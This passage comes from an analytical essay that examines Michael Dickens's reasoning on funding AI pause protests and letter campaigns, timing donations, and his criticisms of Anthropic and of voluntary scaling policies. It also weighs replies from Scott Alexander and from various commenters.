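Such evidence may be so scarce because detecting small effects takes very large samples. Suppose support varies between otherwise similar towns by about 1 percentage point. With 50 dry towns and 50 wet ones, the 0.4-point difference in the illustration is twice the standard error, just enough to detect. If the protests are fifty times smaller and the effect shrinks in proportion, the difference is 0.008 points, and a study would need 2,500 times as many towns, or 250,000. Small protests could therefore be worth their cost without anyone being able to show it. They could also do nothing, if a protest has to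 reach a certain size before newspapers or politicians notice.

Dickens has another reason to fund small protests. He thinks most of their expected value comes from a small chance that they grow a lot, either through their own momentum or because some event suddenly makes many more people afraid of AI. This reason fits the evidence better, since a movement that grew would become the kind of nationwide protest the studies cover. But the studies start with protests that were already large, so they don't measure how often a small one becomes large.

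He concedes that pause protests had no big visible effects in the year to November 2025, which he had expected and counted as weak evidence against them. Given where he thinks their value lies, that is about right. Suppose the movement had a 10% chance of eventually taking off, and that a movement that will take off has a 20% chance of showing it in any one year. A year without results would then lower the 10% to about 8%. But five in a row would lower it to about 3.5%, so he can't keep treating the lack of results as weak evidence indefinitely.

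### Blockades and letters

Stop AI has blocked traffic and the entrances to OpenAI's offices. In 2024 Dickens thought such tactics might be especially effective but were also likely to backfire. He had listened to an interview in which the founders kept changing their explanation. They said they blocked the office to stop employees from building dangerous AI, but when asked why they also blocked traffic, which delays people who aren't involved, they said it was to raise awareness.

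In November 2025 he reviewed research on disruptive and violent protests and found the evidence on disruption mixed. He was about as uncertain as before, but he now knew that this wasn't because he hadn't looked. He thinks Stop AI is morally justified in nonviolently blockading AI companies' offices, because the companies are building something that could kill everyone. His only objection is that blockades don't seem to work very well.

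Letters to politicians may matter more than the protests. In May 2025 PauseAI US organised a campaign asking members of Congress not to impose a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation, and it later ran another supporting the AI Risk Evaluation Act. Dickens estimated the cost-effectiveness of such campaigns, decided they looked valuable, and suggested they could be the group's most important function. He said this hadn't occurred to him the year before, which isn't quite right, since in 2024 he had praised the group for getting volunteers to write to Congress and called such work neglected. PauseAI US also describes workshops where members of the public learned to email and call California's legislators during the SB 1047 hearings.

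A letter reduces the risk of extinction only if it helps change a politician's vote, that vote helps decide whether the bill passes, and the resulting law makes extinction less likely. The last step looks weakest, because both 2025 campaigns concerned laws milder than a halt, and Dickens doesn't expect such laws to be enough. The value of the letters therefore depends mostly on his claim that these laws make a later halt easier.

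### Could the campaign do harm?

One commenter said that gifts to PauseAI US do more harm than good. The blogger Scott Alexander was undecided, but in a comment in November 2024 he described how this could happen. He thought that the most important factor might be how the big AI companies act when AI starts to speed up its own development. Human survival could depend on a meeting at OpenAI about whether to put 10% or 20% of its AI systems to work on alignment. The executives might choose 20% if they saw alignment as something their peers admired, but not if they associated it with a hated group of activists. Five more bills like SB 1047 might not make up for that change in attitude.

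Dickens conceded part of Alexander's comment and said it had made him more uncertain. But he replied that the scenario needs several strong assumptions: that alignment is basically easy, that AI improves slowly enough for such meetings to matter, and that company leaders can be won over by making safety seem cool. He also said he didn't expect pause protests to work either. Alexander accepted the assumption about the speed of AI progress but thought the one about company leaders was trivial, since the companies already have alignment teams and must discuss their budgets. He said alignment didn't have to be easy, because thousands of AI systems working on it would only have to get further than a lone human genius with a new approach.

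Alexander is probably right that executives can be persuaded at the margin. But his argument holds only if the protests are large enough to affect what executives think, and a group with three staff may be too small for that, just as it may be too small to move public opinion. If the movement grows, the possible benefit and the possible harm both grow. Dickens's funding then makes sense if he expects more from a law that stops development than from goodwill inside the companies, which he does mainly because he is pessimistic about alignment.

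Alexander was most hopeful about preparing now for a pause campaign that might come later, when everyone could see that something extraordinary was happening. That is compatible with funding PauseAI US, since a campaign that has to grow quickly needs experienced organisers. It also raises the question of how much money to keep for later.

### Giving now or later

Dickens put much of the money he made at a technology startup into his donor-advised fund, and he now earns very little, so the fund may supply most of his lifetime giving. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), he worked out how fast to spend it. He assumes that money stops mattering after the singularity, when AI transforms everything. The effects of early gifts can compound, while later gifts benefit from better information. Since he doesn't know which matters more, he would like to give the same amount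 every year until the singularity.

He doesn't know the date, so he splits the money between possible dates. If the singularity is equally likely to come in five years or in ten, half the money follows a five-year plan and half a ten-year plan. He would then give 15% of the original sum in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. In general, the share to give in year T is

D(T) = Σ p(t) / t, summed over every year t from T onwards

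where p(t) is the probability that the singularity comes in year t. With a median of seven years, he would give around 20% in the first year and less each year after that. He would also recalculate before each donation. The plan can leave money unspent: in the two-date example, a quarter of the fund is still there if the singularity comes in year five.

The model leaves out investment returns. A commenter, OscarD, thought this was a serious omission because funds that bet on AI might return 50–100% a year. Dickens replied that a few excellent years are no reason to expect more of them. He generally assumes 5% after inflation, which would hardly change the result. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, said his own giving depends on his expectation that other people will give more as they get richer and more worried about AI. This is a good reason for Dickens to give early, because if large donors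 eventually arrive, his donations matter most while groups like PauseAI US still have almost no money.

He returned to the subject in October 2026 on Philosophical Multicore, where he said he had been trying for eight years to develop a good model. The following month, in a post about his 2026 donations, he wrote that he hadn't wanted to spend 200 hours deciding, as he had the year before for a gift of $40,000.

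But his posts also affect what other people give. One reader who had donated almost $30,000 over the previous year, 70% of it to AI policy groups, mainly Palisade, told Dickens that his posts had inspired a large part of that giving. The quality of his reviews therefore matters to other donors, and Dickens has been inconsistent about whether he is qualified to write them. In November 2024 he wrote both that he was qualified enough to evaluate policy organisations and that he wasn't. A year later he said again that he wasn't, but that he didn't trust anyone else enough to let them do it for him.

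## Why does he distrust Anthropic, and what are the replies?

As far as Dickens can tell, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the least unethical of the big AI companies, but he still thinks it does great harm. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, he wrote that anyone building technology that endangers every sentient being must meet an extremely high standard of honesty, and that Anthropic falls "embarrassingly, horrifyingly short" of it.

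Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. Dubach splits their reasoning into two claims. The first is that powerful AI is coming anyway, so companies that care about safety have to be at the frontier. The second is that by competing on safety, such companies can get their rivals to raise their own safety standards in a "race to the top".

### Does safety research need the strongest models?

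Dickens had heard people at Anthropic argue that the company must build state-of-the-art models to learn how to align them. Anthropic's reasoning, set out in its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, is that some of the most serious problems may appear only in AI close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models.

In 2024 Dickens answered that Anthropic could learn nearly as much from models three quarters as good as the best (credence 90%). It could also make deals to study other companies' best models, if they agreed (98%). He was 90% confident that many plausible kinds of alignment research don't need the best models. In a LessWrong comment from about the same time, he gave less than a 50% chance that Anthropic has to push the frontier to do its research. He suggested it could stay a little behind and compete on ease of use, since a model 25% worse might be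 nearly as profitable.

This works well for research into general methods, but less well for dangers that first arise in the newest models, because a company that stays behind can study those dangers only after someone else has built the models. The delay matters little if the danger is mild at first, but a great deal if the first model to show it can already do serious damage.

Access deals would remove the delay, but only if other companies agreed to them. Dickens noted in 2024 that companies often refused access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A competitor would probably find access even harder to get. Dickens also expected companies to carry on even if METR found something harmful.

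He has also asked on LessWrong whether Anthropic's research makes a visible difference to its products. If Anthropic does more alignment work than Meta, Claude should behave better than Meta's Llama models, but he wasn't sure how to test this. Even if Claude clearly behaved better, that would be weak evidence about superintelligence.

### What Anthropic said about the frontier

In 2024 Dickens accused Anthropic of "almost-but-not-technically lying" about whether it would advance capabilities. In a 2025 LessWrong quick take, he wrote that it had made a promise, with a loophole, not to push the frontier, and had then pushed it.

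*Core Views on AI Safety* said that Anthropic didn't want to speed up capabilities and had held back its first Claude model, trained in 2022, until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In public, Anthropic described this policy without committing to keep it, but its leaders reportedly made a firmer promise in private. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than rival models on most common tests.

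On this evidence, Anthropic let people keep believing in a restraint it had given up. That is close to what Dickens alleged in 2024, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic lied. Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Safety and Governance Fund, makes a separate, longer case in *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy*. One reader of that essay objected that company leaders sometimes need to change their minds, so a gap between words and actions isn't necessarily deception. That objection is fair, but a company can tell people when it changes its mind about something this important.

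Dickens's quick take also accuses Anthropic of lying about its ties to effective altruism, which he thought relevant to its trustworthiness but not to extinction. He adds that the company successfully weakened SB 1047, the California safety bill. Anthropic did seek changes to the bill, and it gave the amended version only lukewarm support. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes a similar complaint about weakened bills. It argues that if Amodei is right about the danger, the US needs stronger regulation quite soon, and Anthropic should push for more than a federal transparency law.

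### Founders who fear extinction

People who want to make AI companies safer from within hope to put someone who cares about extinction in a position of influence. Dickens replied that Anthropic had already tried this. He argued that its founders care about extinction and hold the most influential positions there are, yet they race to build superintelligence while admitting they don't know how to make it safe. In a footnote he said he couldn't understand the psychology, since by their own stated beliefs people like Amodei are risking their lives for profit.

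The founding thesis offers a simpler explanation. Someone who thinks AI is coming anyway, and that a careful company would build it more safely, can fear extinction and race without any contradiction. Whether racing helps then depends on a comparison. As an illustration, which is not Dickens's, Anthropic's presence lowers the overall risk if

q · (r − s) > a

where r is the chance of catastrophe if a rival leads, s is the chance if Anthropic leads, q is the chance that Anthropic's presence puts it in the lead instead of a rival, and a is the risk added by a faster race. If r is 67%, s is 52% and q is 20%, the left side is 3 percentage points. Anthropic then does net harm if the faster race adds more than 3 points. A successful race to the top would also lower r, which the formula leaves out.

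Dickens put the chance of catastrophe at about two in three if AI companies follow their current plans. Someone that pessimistic about every company will probably think s is close to r, which means Anthropic offers little benefit to offset the harm of a faster race. So the founders' behaviour shows that people who accept the thesis use their influence to keep racing, not that insiders have no influence.

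Dickens suspects worse motives in some cases. In a quick take, he pointed out that many AI safety people stand to make money from faster progress, and many enjoy the machine-learning work a pause would stop. Some have told him they would accept a higher risk of extinction for a better chance of living forever. He guessed that for every group that is open about its motives, three or more only pretend to care about existential risk. A commenter who works on safety at Google DeepMind strongly disagreed, and would be shocked if half of the safety staff they had in mind weren't highly motivated by reducing that risk, but thought it more reasonable to be sceptical of senior leaders.

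The three-to-one guess isn't based on data, and the commenter's impression comes from colleagues and friends. But Dickens has kept to his view. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, he wrote that a large minority of people in AI safety were predictably making things worse. He also said he was wary of groups that seem to think superintelligence will be safe only if they build it.

### Responsible scaling policies

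A responsible scaling policy is a company's own commitment to add safeguards, or stop, when its models reach stated levels of dangerous capability. Dickens wrote a long attack on these policies in 2024 and then cut it because he found their supporters didn't much like them either. Their leading advocates said a full pause would be better but wasn't feasible, so a scaling policy was a reasonable compromise.

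The remaining disagreement was about how large the downsides of a pause would be and whether companies would keep their word. Dickens would have been more hopeful about a version that governments enforced. He also noted that hardware overhang can't be a reason to prefer a scaling policy to a pause, because a policy that actually stops a company creates an overhang too.

If Anthropic really needed frontier models for alignment research, he argued, it would do the following:

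1. Stop developing AI temporarily.
2. Learn everything it can about alignment from its current model.
3. Publish a report on how it would use a more capable AI to improve alignment.
4. Get outside alignment researchers to review the report.
5. Resume only if the reviewers strongly agree that the report is reasonable.

This resembles a scaling policy in which outsiders decide when to restart. The last step is very demanding. Dickens wrote that two well-informed researchers could study the field's progress in detail and reach totally different answers about how close it is to success. If so, reviewers might never strongly agree, and a company that followed the steps might never restart.

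Anthropic has since moved the other way. In February 2026 it revised its policy, saying that if responsible developers paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could become less safe. It separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense with competitors "blazing ahead".

Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to stop is the best evidence for Dickens's doubts about voluntary policies. Such a promise matters most when competition is fierce, and Anthropic gave competition as its reason for withdrawing it. Anthropic may still be right that stopping alone would do little good, but that is a reason to want governments to stop everyone. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, included a statement in his newsletter that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", and that the world lacks the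 tools to deliberately slow all frontier AI development. That is closer to Dickens's view than Amodei's description of a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

### With the companies or against them

Dickens was 80% confident that, at the margin, it is better to work against AI companies than with them, though he said he had only weak evidence. His main argument was that the most powerful models are both the most profitable and the most dangerous, so any rule that prevents extinction will cost the companies a lot of money, and rules the companies like won't be good enough. He wrote that safety advocates might lose a political fight with the companies, but would definitely lose if they let the companies choose the regulations.

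For evidence, he listed what had happened to people who tried to work with the companies:

- OpenAI made people who had worked there sign agreements not to disparage it.
- OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to alignment research. A year later, the leaders of the alignment team said that they had never received it. Much of the team quit, and OpenAI disbanded it.
- Geoffrey Hinton left Google partly because he felt he was censoring himself.
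- OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to remove Helen Toner from the board after she criticised the company's safety.
- Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million for a board seat. The board later fired Altman, but he came back and the safety-minded directors lost their places.

He also cited a 1968 article on the Vietnam War in which James C. Thomson argued that officials who disagreed with the war kept quiet to build up influence and then never used it. Daniel Kokotajlo says he saw the same thing at OpenAI, where he used to work.

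Dickens overstated his case when he concluded that working within the company had made things "definitively worse" in every case on the list. Hinton's departure shows that a company can limit what its staff say, but it doesn't show that he made Google more dangerous by staying as long as he did. The literal wording of the computing pledge may have given OpenAI until 2027, although denying the team computing power clearly broke the pledge's spirit. Four of the five cases concern OpenAI and none concerns Anthropic, which Dickens admitted seems easier to influence. He did mention one possible success, a method that safety-minded staff at OpenAI developed for training models on people's ratings of their answers, but he wasn't convinced that it reduces existential risk.

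### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander replied at length on December 31, 2024. He thought Dickens had picked cases where working inside a system went badly and left out those where it went well. Abraham Lincoln gained power within a federal government that had supported slavery, then helped end it. Jimmy Carter, in Alexander's telling, became governor of Georgia by pretending to be a racist, then ended segregation there. Similarly, scholars who change an academic consensus usually have to earn a doctorate and some prestige first.

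Alexander's examples are just as selective as Dickens's, and the political ones don't apply easily to AI companies. A governor has the legal power to change policy, while a safety researcher at an AI company usually doesn't. Even OpenAI's board, which had the power to dismiss its chief executive, had to reinstate him after doing so.

Alexander's comparison with a world without Anthropic is more persuasive. He thought that if nobody who cared about alignment had ever founded an AI company, the leaders might be Meta, Baidu and a Google without DeepMind. They would have little interest in alignment and be perhaps one to five years behind where AI companies actually were. He couldn't say whether having alignment teams at most of the big companies was worth losing those years. He also doubted that anyone would have used the extra time well, because a fair comparison would also have to remove the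 public discussion of alignment that inspired the founders.

Alexander worried about losing the companies' goodwill, so he leaned towards backing whatever activism achieves the most for the goodwill it uses up. In his reply the next day, Dickens said he had become more uncertain because many good things have happened through people gaining influence within a system. But he didn't accept the argument about goodwill, because it relies on strong assumptions about alignment, the pace of AI and company leaders.

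Another commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, asked why so many safety-minded people had quit OpenAI if staying was so valuable. They knew the company from the inside, so their choice is some evidence for Dickens's view.

### Should a company shut itself down?

By June 2026 Dickens was asking for more than a temporary stop. In *A frontier AI company should shut down* (Dickens, 2026), he urged any one of the leading companies to close and say publicly that it was closing because its technology might kill everyone. He didn't expect this alone to bring about regulation or a general slowdown. But several companies had said they might prefer to slow down if their rivals would too, and he thought a shutdown would show them that coordination was possible.

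A shutdown would also be harder to dismiss than a warning, because a company that gave up hundreds of billions of dollars would at least have shown that it meant what it said. When Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned publicly that AI could end humanity, Fortune (2026) complained that he had offered no proof and hadn't named any project that could be stopped.

Commenters doubted that the public would see it that way. David T thought most people would see a loss-making business looking for an excuse, unless the company was OpenAI or Anthropic. JoshYou expected a fierce backlash against AI safety among technology executives and pro-business politicians. On LessWrong, a commenter on *A frontier AI company should shut down* imagined an unscrupulous rival telling investors that AI was now so powerful that a competitor had closed, and that its own version was safe. Dickens agreed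 there was minimal chance of a company shutting down under current circumstances, but he wanted to say publicly that one should.

He dismissed the fear that investors would sue as almost the worst excuse he could think of. As he understood it, Anthropic could legally close because it is a public benefit corporation, which can weigh a public mission against profit. Another LessWrong commenter thought Anthropic might well win in court, but expected the US government to demand its models, chips and research for national security reasons. The commenter still thought a shutdown could slow AI down, because Anthropic's researchers would no longer be advancing it.

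Several commenters preferred a freeze, in which a company would stop building new models but continue selling the ones it has. It would keep its income, its safety staff and a strong model to study. That model would probably be well behind the best within a year or two, but if Dickens is right that models three quarters as good are nearly as useful for safety research, the company's safety research would suffer little.
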